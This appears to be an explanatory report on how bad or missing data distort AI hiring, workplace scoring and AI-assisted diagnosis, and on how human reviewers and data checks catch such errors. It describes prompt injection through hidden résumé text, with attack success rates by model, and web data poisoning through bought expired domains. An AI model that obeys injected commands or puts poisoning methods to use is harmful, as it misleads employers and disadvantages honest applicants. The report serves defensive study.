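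The software then matches these fields to the job advertisement. If the advertisement asks for a British certificate and the software doesn't recognise the Polish equivalent, it treats her as unqualified. She also spent fourteen months caring for her mother, and her employment dates show the gap but not the reason. In *Hidden Workers* (2021), Joseph Fuller and colleagues at Harvard Business School reported that about half of the employers they surveyed screened out people with gaps of more than six months. Of the employers, 88 per cent agreed that their systems rejected qualified, highly skilled candidates who did not match the exact criteria.

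An LLM can read the whole résumé and may recognise the Polish certificate, but its ranking can depend on presentation. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, kept candidates' qualifications the same while changing the wording, layout and quality of text extraction. Screening decisions were unstable across the six open-model set-ups they tested. The results also depend on the model. Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, gave three models the same 463 pairs of jobs and candidates. A small DeepSeek model rated 80 per cent of the candidates as possible or strong matches, while Gemini 2.5 Flash gave those ratings to 20 per cent.

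Past hiring decisions can also skew how a tool ranks applicants. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned an experimental recruiting tool that marked down résumés containing the word "women's". The tool had learned to do this from ten years of résumés, most of them from men.

Automated interviews can lose information through faulty transcription. In 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union filed a complaint on behalf of a deaf woman after the software company Intuit refused her a promotion following a video interview on HireVue's platform. The complaint alleged that automated speech recognition works poorly for deaf speakers. HireVue replied that Intuit had not used its AI assessment. Applicants can also supply misleading evidence in interviews. *Can AI ‘prompt-injections’ actually help you land a job interview?* (Dodds, 2025) cites a Greenhouse survey in which 24 per cent of US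 candidates said they had consulted AI during interviews.

### How common is hidden text?

Some résumés contain text that software reads but a human reviewer can't see. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched 196,682 real résumés from the recruitment company hireEZ for such text and flagged 2,030, about 1 per cent. More than 90 per cent of these hid qualifications, such as lists of skills, and the rest hid commands to an LLM. Only the commands are prompt injection in the strict sense, while the hidden qualifications poison the data the software consults. Applicants were already hiding qualifications by 2019, before LLM screening became common.

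The true share could be somewhat lower or much higher. A manual check suggested that about 14 per cent of the flags were false alarms, which would reduce the share to 0.9 per cent. The researchers also read 100 résumés that both of their detectors had passed, and found no hidden text. But with a sample of only 100, up to about 3 per cent of the résumés that passed could still contain hidden text.

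In their abstract, Zhang and colleagues describe a noticeable increase in manipulated résumés over the past one to two years, but their figures show a peak followed by a decline. In the collection covering the longest period, the share of manipulated résumés was 0.6 to 0.8 per cent until the end of 2023, about 1.2 per cent in 2024 and 0.67 per cent in the second half of 2025. In their other collection, the estimated number of manipulated résumés still grew because the total number of résumés did.

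Companies' own estimates vary more. The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025) reports that Greenhouse, a hiring platform, found attempts to trick AI in 1 per cent of résumés, while the staffing firm ManpowerGroup found hidden text in roughly 10 per cent of those it scanned with AI. ManpowerGroup's head of data science said the share of all its résumés with hidden text was probably a single-digit percentage.

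Surveys give a far higher figure. According to Fortune (2025), 41 per cent of US job seekers told Greenhouse they had used hidden text to get past AI filters. The survey counts people who have ever done this, whereas a detector counts documents, but that alone hardly explains a fortyfold difference. Some respondents may have taken the question to cover more than hidden text.

### Does hidden text change the ranking?

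Zhang and colleagues did not test whether the hidden text worked. In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked two LLMs to rank ten synthetic résumés for an IT support job. They added one sentence to one résumé. It contained either praise for the candidate or an instruction to the model on how to rank them, but no new qualification.

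When all ten candidates were equally qualified, adding either sentence moved the résumé up more than four places on average in DeepSeek-V3.2's ranking. The largest possible average gain was 4.5 places, from the average position of 5.5 to first, so the manipulated résumé must have finished first or close to it in most rounds. GPT-4o-mini, an older model, moved the résumé up 0.6 places for praise and 2.4 for a command.

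In another test, half of the ten candidates had ten years of experience and half had five. Baxi and colleagues conclude that manipulation can occasionally put a weaker candidate ahead of a stronger one, but their DeepSeek results suggest a larger effect. A command raised weaker candidates by an average of 6.5 places. Even if the weaker candidates had started in the bottom five places, their average place would have been eighth, so the manipulated résumé must have averaged place 1.5 or better, ahead of almost every stronger candidate.

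Mu and colleagues used 150 pairs of real job advertisements and professional profiles. Their models rated each candidate as no match, a potential match or a strong match. An attack counted as successful if the rating rose. The table gives success rates for five of the model set-ups.

| Model | Command | Hidden skills | Invented experience | False job requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82.6% | 82.4% | 99.6% | 99.5% |
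| GPT-5 Mini, minimal reasoning | 92.3% | 93.7% | 97.1% | 95.9% |
| GPT-5 Mini, high reasoning | 20.6% | 9.1% | 16.6% | 38.1% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 12.6% | 6.6% | 40.0% | 97.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.1% | 8.3% | 19.2% | 50.8% |

More reasoning made GPT-5 Mini much harder to manipulate. An employer that uses a cheap, fast setting to screen thousands of applications may therefore be more exposed to manipulation. Models can also rate the same résumé differently from run to run, so the lowest figures may be partly due to chance.

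A higher rating can be correct, so the researchers also looked at 19 pairs in which three people with hiring experience all judged the candidate unsuitable. The models rated these candidates as potential or strong matches 5.3 per cent of the time without manipulation and 42.2 per cent of the time with it.

These models are no longer the newest, and a commercial screening product does more than pass a résumé to an LLM. Experts told Dodds that the trick now rarely works, because modern systems extract only selected facts and many recruiters rely on screening questions, which hidden text doesn't affect. Some of these experts work for companies that sell or use such systems, so they have an interest in saying this.

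### Defences that reject honest applicants

Mu and colleagues tried defending an open model with an instruction to reject anyone who tried to cheat and with extra training to recognise foreign instructions. Together, these defences reduced the attacks' success rate by 26.3 percentage points. But the model also accepted fewer unmanipulated applications, 26.8 per cent instead of 46.2 per cent, so it rejected about two in five of the honest applicants it would otherwise have accepted.

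Barach (2026), in *ResumeShield*, tested filters and the separation of the employer's instructions from the candidate's text. Filters alone left 16.7 per cent of attacks working, while separation stopped them all. However, the test used a simulated screener programmed to ignore commands in the candidate's section, so separation was bound to succeed. A real LLM may still obey those commands. Separation also doesn't protect against false qualifications, because the model is supposed to treat the candidate's text as evidence. Barach advises employers to send flagged résumés to a person, because automatic rejection could punish someone for unusual formatting.

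### Why applicants do it, and who pays

Many applicants see hidden text as a fair response to employers who screen them by machine. Fame Razak, a technology consultant in London, told the New York Times, in a report reprinted by The Star, "If it's OK for them, then surely it's OK for me." He received five interview invitations within days of adding a hidden instruction, though at least one recruiter rejected him after finding it. A recent graduate got one interview from about 60 ordinary applications and six from about 30 with hidden prompts. Her results may have improved for other reasons, and applicants whose hidden prompts failed are less likely to tell a reporter.

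An applicant may not know about the text. ManpowerGroup's head of data science told Dodds that recruiters or résumé-sending services could be adding it.

If a candidate cheats to move from sixth to second in a ranking, four others each drop one place. If the employer interviews only three people, whoever was third loses the interview, and may be as frustrated with automated screening as the candidate who cheated. As more candidates in Baxi and colleagues' tests added the same sentence, its benefit fell towards zero. Widespread cheating would therefore leave most applicants no better off, while anyone who refused to cheat could fall behind.

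### Another person's criminal record

Before hiring someone, an employer may pay a company to search court records for convictions. Many of these records contain no national identification number, and matching them to the applicant by name and date of birth can pick out the wrong person if the name is common. Suppose 40,000 adults share a name, and their birth dates are spread evenly over 60 years, or about 21,900 dates. On average, almost two of them were born on each date.

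In 2019 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sued Sterling Infosystems, a background-check company, alleging that the company's procedures increased the risk of attaching criminal records to applicants who merely had the same name as the offender. Sterling agreed to pay $6 million to affected consumers and a $2.5 million penalty. Because the case was settled, no court ruled on the allegations.

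A background report, like a merged credit file, can contain a genuine record that belongs to someone else. US law generally requires an employer to give applicants a copy of the report before rejecting them because of it. The applicant can then discover the mistake, but the employer may fill the job before anyone corrects it.

### What Workday's accusers have yet to prove

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in 2023 after more than 100 rejections from employers that used its systems. According to Financial Express' *‘Job application rejected at 1:30 AM’*, a rejection email sent in the middle of a weekend night convinced him no human had read his application. The time suggests software sent the email, but a person could have made the decision earlier.

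In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case against Workday continue on the theory that the company might have acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join an age discrimination claim. More than 15,000 have done so.

ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* describes a further ruling, in June 2026, which allowed a claim to proceed that Workday's software disadvantages people with disabilities or illnesses by using career gaps and other proxies. Another plaintiff, Jill Hughes, says some rejections were for lacking minimum requirements that she met. Workday denies the claims and says its customers control their own hiring.

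In September the plaintiffs asked the court to let them sue on behalf of much larger groups, based on race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked the judge to break up the age group. Workday argued that there was no evidence its AI had scored those applicants, and that each customer switches on and configures the tools. Mills's *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (2026) reports that the hearing is set for 9 March 2027. The court has not found that the software discriminated against anyone.

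The case combines two kinds of complaint. If Hughes is right, someone or something misread or lost the facts in her applications, which could happen to an applicant of any age or race. The claim about career gaps doesn't depend on false data, because rejecting people for accurately recorded gaps can still disadvantage those who were ill. Correcting the records would help only with the first problem.

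### Eightfold's secret scores

Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued another hiring software company, Eightfold AI, in a California court in January 2026. According to National Law Review's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* (2026), they accuse it of secretly scoring applicants from 0 to 5, based partly on inaccurate or incomplete third-party data. They also allege that employers often discard low-scoring applicants before a person looks at them.

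The plaintiffs argue that the scores are consumer reports, like credit reports, so applicants should have been able to see and dispute them. They do not claim that the scores are biased. Eightfold says it uses only information from candidates and employers. In *Lawsuit targets AI hiring systems used by Microsoft and Salesforce*, Jacobs quotes a spokesman who denied that the company collects data from social media. The case was still testing the consumer-report theory at the start of October 2026, according to *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026).

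Mondaq's *AI Hiring Under Fire* quotes Kistler's complaint to the New York Times: "they're not giving me any feedback, so I can't address the issues". If software has lost the dates of the bookkeeper's jobs, she could fix the problem in minutes by changing her résumé's layout. But nobody tells her, so she sends the same file to the next employer, and if that employer uses the same software, she may fail again for the same reason.

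An applicant wrongly rejected because of bad data may spend months without wages or accept a worse job, while the employer hires someone less suitable. These losses are hard to count because the employer sees job performance only for the people it hires, a problem known as selective labels, so its own records won't reveal the mistake.

An applicant who obtained the full record might still struggle to prove that a rejection was wrong. When Mu and colleagues asked three people with hiring experience whether candidates matched a job, all three agreed on only 25 of 61 candidate-job pairs.

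### Scores for people already employed

Employers also use software to score staff, allocate shifts and identify people for dismissal. This software has only the data its devices record. A warehouse scanner can show that a worker scanned nothing for ten minutes, but not whether he was idle, helping an injured colleague or waiting for someone to repair a conveyor belt.

The Verge reported in 2019 that Amazon had dismissed about 300 people for low productivity at one Baltimore warehouse in a little over a year. Amazon's system tracked work rates and automatically generated warnings and dismissals, though the company said supervisors could override it. The total does not show how many of them were dismissed because the record left out a good reason for a pause.

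A court in Bologna examined a similar gap in the data of the food delivery company Deliveroo. Deliveroo scored its Italian riders on how reliably they turned up for booked shifts and how often they worked at the busiest times. Riders with the best scores could book the next week's shifts from 11 am on Monday, while others had to wait until 3 pm or 5 pm, when fewer good shifts remained. Riders who missed a shift without cancelling at least 24 hours ahead could lose points, whether they had overslept, fallen ill or gone on strike.

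On 31 December 2020 the court ruled that this was indirect discrimination, because the system treated protected reasons for absence like any other. It ordered Deliveroo to pay 50,000 euros to the trade unions that brought the case. Deliveroo, which had already stopped using the system, objected that nobody had proved an actual case of discrimination. The court based its ruling on how the scoring worked and did not measure how many shifts any rider had lost. It also noted that Deliveroo already made exceptions for some absences, such as those caused by faults in its own app, so the company could have recorded other reasons too.

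## Can a human reviewer catch a recommendation built on bad data?

Michigan used software to accuse people of fraud without any human check, and Deliveroo used software to score riders without anyone asking why they had missed a shift. An obvious remedy is to have a person review each recommendation before it takes effect, and the law often requires something similar. How much this helps depends on what reviewers can see and how closely they examine advice that is usually right.

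### Two kinds of error

Automation bias leads reviewers to make errors of commission, such as approving a carpenter's loan because a forged bank statement produced a good score. It also leads to errors of omission, such as overlooking his other loan when it is missing from his credit file and the assistant gives no warning. Errors of omission are a particular danger when data are missing.

Human reviewers missed software errors before LLMs. *Black Box Warning* (2023), an article about LLMs in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of heart tracings that software had misread as atrial fibrillation. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10 per cent of cases led to unnecessary drugs. They could correct the rest because they had the tracing as well as the software's reading. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews studies of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses,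 including evidence that readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI missed a cancer.

### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs time to examine the case, the competence to judge it, the authority to change the decision, and evidence that did not pass through the system that made the recommendation.

Some reviewers have almost no time to check a recommendation. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, a US health insurer, had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each of more than 300,000 payment requests they rejected with the help of software. Cigna disputed the report and said the process sped up payment for routine care, but nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds. Reviewers may also lack the authority to correct a mistake. Glenn Rodríguez persuaded a member of the prison staff that his risk assessment needed correcting, but his score stayed the same.

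Even a reviewer with unlimited time and full authority can't detect a corrupted source from an output that looks normal. Let b be the share of recommendations that rest on bad data, u the probability that bad data produce a particular output, and v the probability that sound data produce it. After seeing only that output, the reviewer should put the probability of bad data at

b·u / (b·u + (1 − b)·v)

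If forged and genuine bank statements are equally likely to produce a default probability of 4.1 per cent and a fluent paragraph in favour of the loan, u equals v and the formula reduces to b, the share of all recommendations that rest on bad data. If that share is 2 per cent, the officer can say only that this recommendation has a 2 per cent chance of resting on bad data.

A reviewer can spot some faults in the output. If a clerk drops a zero and an applicant's income appears as 400 euros against rent of 900, the summary will look absurd. Forgers, however, choose figures that look ordinary, so the reviewer needs evidence from another source, such as a statement sent directly by the applicant's bank. The assistant's summary isn't independent evidence, and a citation counts only if the reviewer opens it.

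### Radiologists with wrong suggestions

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) is the best-known measurement of automation bias from before LLMs. The researchers asked 27 radiologists to rate 40 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong.

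| Radiologists | Correct ratings with a correct suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists could check each suggestion against the image itself, yet even the very experienced ones gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Every image came with a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how well they would have done without one. Sánchez treats evidence of this kind as a signal that needs confirmation, because it comes from single or limited studies.

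In other experiments, which did include a comparison without AI, bad advice led to lower accuracy than no advice. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 US clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. Advice from deliberately biased models, including one that diagnosed pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over, reduced their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points from a baseline of 73 per cent. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice also pushed accuracy below the level without AI.

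### Physicians with flawed LLM advice

Unlike a bare rating, an LLM can explain a wrong diagnosis persuasively. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan that tested how erroneous LLM recommendations affect physicians' diagnoses. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, conventional sources or both. Half received unaltered recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases.

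Physicians who received unaltered advice averaged 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3 per cent for those who received flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5 per cent of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1 per cent with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6).

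These averages include the three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the flawed advice affected only the other three, the loss in those was about twice as large, or roughly 28 points for reasoning and 37 for the first-choice diagnosis. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70 per cent of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT's advice. No group worked without AI, so the trial can't show whether the flawed advice was worse than none.

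A doctor may also agree with a wrong suggestion without being influenced by it, because some cases mislead both people and software. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, separated influence from independent agreement by running an AI assistant in the background even when doctors couldn't see it. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 consultations with simulated patients. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it 55.8 per cent of the time if the suggestion was visible and 38.8 per cent if it was hidden. The difference of 17 points was not statistically significant. Much of the apparent deference may therefore have been doctors independently making the same mistake as the assistant.

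The assistant also helped the doctors, who included a correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6 per cent of consultations with it and 62.3 per cent without it. The doctors without it could not consult any other source, and one of the researchers is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

### An invented disease and better diagnoses

In *Hallucination by proxy in LLM-assisted differential diagnosis*, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) asked 41 physicians to diagnose brain MRI scans with the help of an LLM that gave both useful and false advice. The researchers had secretly instructed the model to suggest "neurocadmiumatosis", a disease that doesn't exist. 山下 (2026) reported the results for the Japanese outlet ITmedia in *AIが生成した“存在しない病名”、研修医の44％が信用 見抜けた医師との差は？*.

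Eighteen of the 41 physicians listed the invented disease as a possible diagnosis. All 18 were among the 26 with at most six months of training in neuroradiology. None of the 15 with more training listed it, but that group is small. Even if 18 per cent of such physicians would list the disease, there would be about a one in twenty chance that nobody in a group of 15 did.

Yet the physicians' overall accuracy rose from 52 to 61 per cent with the LLM's help, and those who accepted the invented disease improved as much as those who rejected it. Accuracy alone would therefore not have revealed the deception. Fifteen of the 18 still ranked the correct diagnosis first and put the invented one second or third. Their median confidence in the invented disease was 37 per cent, compared with 80 per cent in their first choice.

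A list of possible diagnoses can include a doubtful one, which may lead to nothing worse than an extra test. A loan officer has to approve or refuse, so can't treat a recommendation based on a forged statement as one possibility among several. The invented disease was also easier to reject than a wrong BI-RADS rating, because someone who knows the field can notice that a disease is unfamiliar, whereas a wrong rating differs from the right one only by degree. This may explain why long experience protected Le Guellec's physicians better than Dratsch's.

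A smaller study of brain scans also found that experience helps reviewers resist false AI findings. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compared how nine readers rated scans with and without false AI findings of an aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in an artery. Inexperienced readers judged 19 of 30 scans unremarkable without AI, but only 7 of 30 when the AI marked a false finding. Very experienced readers judged 19 of 30 unremarkable in both conditions.

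But *LLM Support in Brain MRI Shows an Expertise Paradox* (2026) reports that inexperienced doctors also have the most to gain from good advice. Keeping LLMs away from a hospital's junior doctors would protect them from invented diseases but deprive them of much of the benefit.

The average benefit can be large when the AI is rarely wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial with 5,264 AI-assisted readings. The AI was wrong in 120 of them (2.3 per cent), while pathologists changed a wrong diagnosis to a correct one in 477 (9.1 per cent). Even if the pathologists had followed every wrong prediction, there would have been about four corrected diagnoses for each error caused by the AI. But as with the forty invented loans, a low overall error rate can hide frequent errors in a small group, such as patients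 with one rare disease.

### Recruiters and public officials

In hiring, a biased recommendation can be impossible to recognise from a single decision. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose among similarly qualified candidates for 16 occupations, with or without advice from a simulated AI. Without AI, or with neutral advice, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one race, participants chose its candidates up to 90 per cent of the time. Each choice was defensible by itself, so the bias appears only when someone counts many choices, which a reviewer who sees one file at a time can't do. The participants were not professional recruiters, who might behave differently.

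In an experiment reported in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua (2022) gave 181 professional recruiters 44 résumés and AI advice of varying quality. Recruiters with the better AI put in less effort and judged applicants less accurately than those with the worse AI. An employer that buys a more accurate system may therefore get less careful review of the system's remaining errors.

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) compared how people in the Netherlands used the same advice from an algorithm and from human experts. In experiments with 605 and 904 participants, people followed the algorithm no more than the experts. But in the second experiment, they followed advice from either source more readily when it matched an ethnic stereotype, which the researchers call selective adherence. If this is common, reviewers are least likely to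 question bad data that confirm a prejudice.

A third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found no selective adherence. It took place soon after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly by using a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest the scandal made officials more alert to discrimination. Their experiment can't show how long that alertness lasts.

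### What happens to 10,000 recommendations?

Suppose a system makes 10,000 recommendations, of which 200 are wrong because they rest on bad data. Inexperienced reviewers correct 19.8 per cent of the wrong ones and very experienced reviewers correct 45.5 per cent, and both groups wrongly reject 5 per cent of the 9,800 sound ones. The correction rates come from Dratsch and colleagues' experiment with radiologists and are only illustrative, since nobody has shown that loan officers or recruiters perform similarly. The first row of the table adds a reviewer who sees only normal-looking outputs and therefore rejects 5 per cent of good and bad recommendations alike.

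| Reviewer | Bad recommendations caught | Bad recommendations that get through | Sound recommendations wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees only the output | 10 | 190 | 490 |
| Inexperienced, sees the evidence | 40 | 160 | 490 |
| Very experienced, sees the evidence | 91 | 109 | 490 |

Even the very experienced reviewers let more than half of the bad recommendations through, and only about one in six of their rejections is justified (91 of 581). If c is the share of bad recommendations that reviewers catch and f the share of sound ones they reject, review reduces the total number of wrong decisions only if

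f < b·c / (1 − b)

With b at 2 per cent, f must stay below 0.4 per cent for inexperienced reviewers and 0.9 per cent for very experienced ones. Review can still be worthwhile at a higher f if a false alarm does much less harm than a bad recommendation. When f is 5 per cent, very experienced reviewers raise about 5.4 false alarms for every bad recommendation they catch, and inexperienced ones about 12. This is worthwhile if each false alarm leads to a ten-minute telephone call, but not if each leads to a refused loan.

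The number of false alarms could be much higher. Dratsch's radiologists departed from a correct suggestion 18 to 20 per cent of the time, and at that rate there would be more than 1,700 false alarms. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) reports that physicians distrusted 4.6 per cent of one system's correct outputs and 52.9 per cent of another's, but these percentages are based on only 5 and 37 cases. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76 per cent for diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74 per cent, while the model alone scored 92 per cent. Some of the physicians with access must have failed to use good advice, either because they rejected it or never asked for it.

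The catch rates may also be too high. Dratsch and colleagues made 30 per cent of their suggestions wrong, compared with 2 per cent in this example, and people are worse at finding rare things. In a study by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), volunteers searching images for a target missed 7 per cent of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did.

### Judging before seeing the advice

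Reviewers can record their own judgement before they see the system's recommendation. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) found that measures of this kind reduced reliance on wrong AI advice more than simple explanations did, but participants disliked the measures that worked best.

An early judgement can also make people stubborn. Fogliato and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, studied 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who had to answer before seeing the AI's findings agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and were less likely to ask a colleague when they disagreed with it. Having reviewers answer first would probably catch more of the 200 bad recommendations and add to the 490 false alarms.

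With ordinary advice, it may matter less whether reviewers see the AI's opinion before or after forming their own. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors diagnosed better with the AI's opinion than with conventional resources, in either order. The trial tested whether AI helps doctors, not whether they can catch corrupted advice.

### Explanations and stated uncertainty

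An explanation should help a reviewer find the step where the reasoning went wrong. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* with 101 US radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 real cases. A control group had no AI. The others received one of three outputs from GPT-4: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

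Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points compared with no AI. The other two formats brought no significant improvement. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors, but their results support this only weakly. GPT-4's own diagnosis was correct in 80 per cent of cases with step-by-step reasoning, 75 per cent with the plain answer and 65 per cent for the first item on the list. The radiologists may have done better partly because the advice was more often correct. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage after the researchers adjusted for the model's correctness, but the advantage was no longer significant when they kept only cases where the model's correctness was the same in every format.

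The radiologists' response to wrong diagnoses is more relevant to bad data. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, they followed the model 30.4 per cent of the time with step-by-step reasoning, 30.6 per cent with the plain answer and 80.0 per cent with the ranked list. These figures come from different sets of cases, because the model made different errors in each format, but they are not evidence that detailed reasoning helped the radiologists notice its mistakes. Jabbour and colleagues also added visual explanations to their biased models' advice, but this did not eliminate the harm.

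An explanation can also be logical but rest on a forged bank statement. The explanation helps the loan officer only if it identifies the statement and the officer then checks that statement with the carpenter's bank.

Reviewers may be better at catching bad recommendations when an AI system states its uncertainty. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people medical questions and gave them answers from a simulated LLM search engine. Participants agreed with the system less often and answered more accurately when its answers expressed doubt in the first person. A general warning seems to help less. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026) cites research in which clinicians followed wrong advice on chest X-rays even after being told that the system was unreliable.

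An expression of doubt is useful only if it appears when the data are bad and not when they are sound. A model can flag a missing blood test if it detects the gap. But four planted reviews praising a valuation firm give it no obvious reason for doubt, and may raise its confidence.

### Planted test cases and a second reader

An organisation rarely knows how many bad recommendations its reviewers miss. It can estimate the share by planting test cases among the real ones, as airports do with software that inserts images of fake weapons into luggage X-rays. If a bank plants 50 files with forged statements and its officers catch 20, their catch rate is about 40 per cent, give or take roughly 14 points. The forgery has to be in the source document, because spotting an obviously absurd recommendation is a different skill. The bank must also remove the test files before they enter its training data.

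Planted cases might also improve attention. Wolfe and colleagues found in 2007 that short periods of practice with frequent targets and full feedback helped people find rare targets afterwards. Their study was about searching images, and it is unknown whether the finding applies to checking AI recommendations.

A second reviewer helps most when the two reviewers' errors are independent. If each catches a share c of the bad recommendations and either can reject one, together they catch

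1 − (1 − c)²

Adding a second reviewer and letting either one reject a recommendation raises the number of bad recommendations caught, out of 200, from 40 to 71 with inexperienced reviewers and from 91 to 141 with very experienced ones. It also raises false alarms from 490 to about 956. If both reviewers must agree to reject a recommendation, false alarms fall to about 25, but the inexperienced pair catches only 8 bad recommendations and the very experienced pair 41. Two reviewers who read the same assistant's summary are unlikely to judge independently, so the second would add less than these figures suggest.

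One person with good software can do at least as well as two people. Sánchez describes the MASAI trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to AI-supported breast screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and reduced the reading workload by 44 per cent. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common in the AI-supported group. This is far stronger evidence than the laboratory experiments, but the system and images were presumably sound, and the trial did not test what happens when someone corrupts either.

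### Training and lost practice

The trial of 44 physicians shows that flawed AI advice can still mislead people who have taken a 20-hour course in AI. Every participant had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped. The results for experienced readers of brain scans suggest that knowledge of the subject may protect reviewers better than knowledge of AI, but nobody has compared the two directly.

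Reviewers may lose the knowledge they need to catch errors if they rely on AI every day. Sánchez cites a study of doctors who used AI to find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. After AI became routine, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 22.4 per cent of the examinations they did without it, down from 28.4 per cent. A before-and-after study can't rule out other causes, such as a change in the patients. But if the loss is real, a hospital that depends on experienced doctors to catch AI errors has to let them do some of their work without AI.

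## Which data checks catch bad or missing inputs?

Even experienced reviewers often approve recommendations that rest on bad data, so it helps to find the bad data before the system uses it. *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote with CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK, lists many ways to do this. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), a follow-up from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, the NSA and others, covers data and models from outside suppliers. The NSA's guidance doesn't measure how many bad records its recommended checks catch, so the case for each check has to rest on how it works and on experiments.

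### Who changed the data?

Provenance is the record of where data came from, who changed them and when. The NSA recommends keeping it in an append-only database, where people can add entries but never alter or delete them. If a bribed employee changes a broker's loans from "defaulted" to "repaid", the record still shows the old labels and the employee's name.

A cryptographic hash is a short code that software calculates from a file, and changing a single character in the file produces a different code. A bank can calculate the hash of its loan records when it approves them and again before each training run. A mismatch between the two hashes reveals any change in between, including deleted records. A digital signature also shows who approved a version. The NSA advises developers to abort the training run and audit the whole database if this check fails.

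Hashes also help against attackers who buy expired web domains that a published training set still lists as sources. The NSA estimates that buying enough domains for an effective attack often costs about $1,000, and sometimes as little as $60. If the list includes a hash for each page, a developer can discard every page that no longer matches its hash. This check doesn't work for newly crawled pages, because they have no earlier version to compare with.

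A hash can't show whether a file was accurate to begin with, and NCSC-NZ warns that it does not reveal changes made before publication. The agency recommends keeping outside data on an isolated system until automated tests have scanned it for poisoning, though these tests find only the kinds of poisoning they are designed to detect.

Access controls limit who can change records. A bank could require a second employee to approve any change from "defaulted" to "repaid", which would stop one bribed employee but not two. This rule would not stop a broker whose associates take out small loans and really repay them.

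### Duplicates, outliers and labels

Removing duplicates stops the same text or loan record from being counted many times. Software can also find near-duplicates, such as two loan records that differ only in the spelling of a name, but it may miss forty invented loans with different names and amounts.

The NSA also advises developers who use web pages to trust an item only if it appears on many different websites, because an attacker would then have to poison all of them. This advice is hard to combine with removing duplicates, because fifty similar pages could be independent confirmations or copies of one press release, and developers cannot tell which from the number of websites alone.

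Outlier tests flag records that differ sharply from the rest, such as an income of four million euros a month. They miss forged records with ordinary figures, and they can flag genuine records that are unusual. If a bank deletes records of seasonal workers because their incomes look erratic, its data contains fewer genuine loans to them, and an attacker can change the group's recorded default rate with fewer fake ones.

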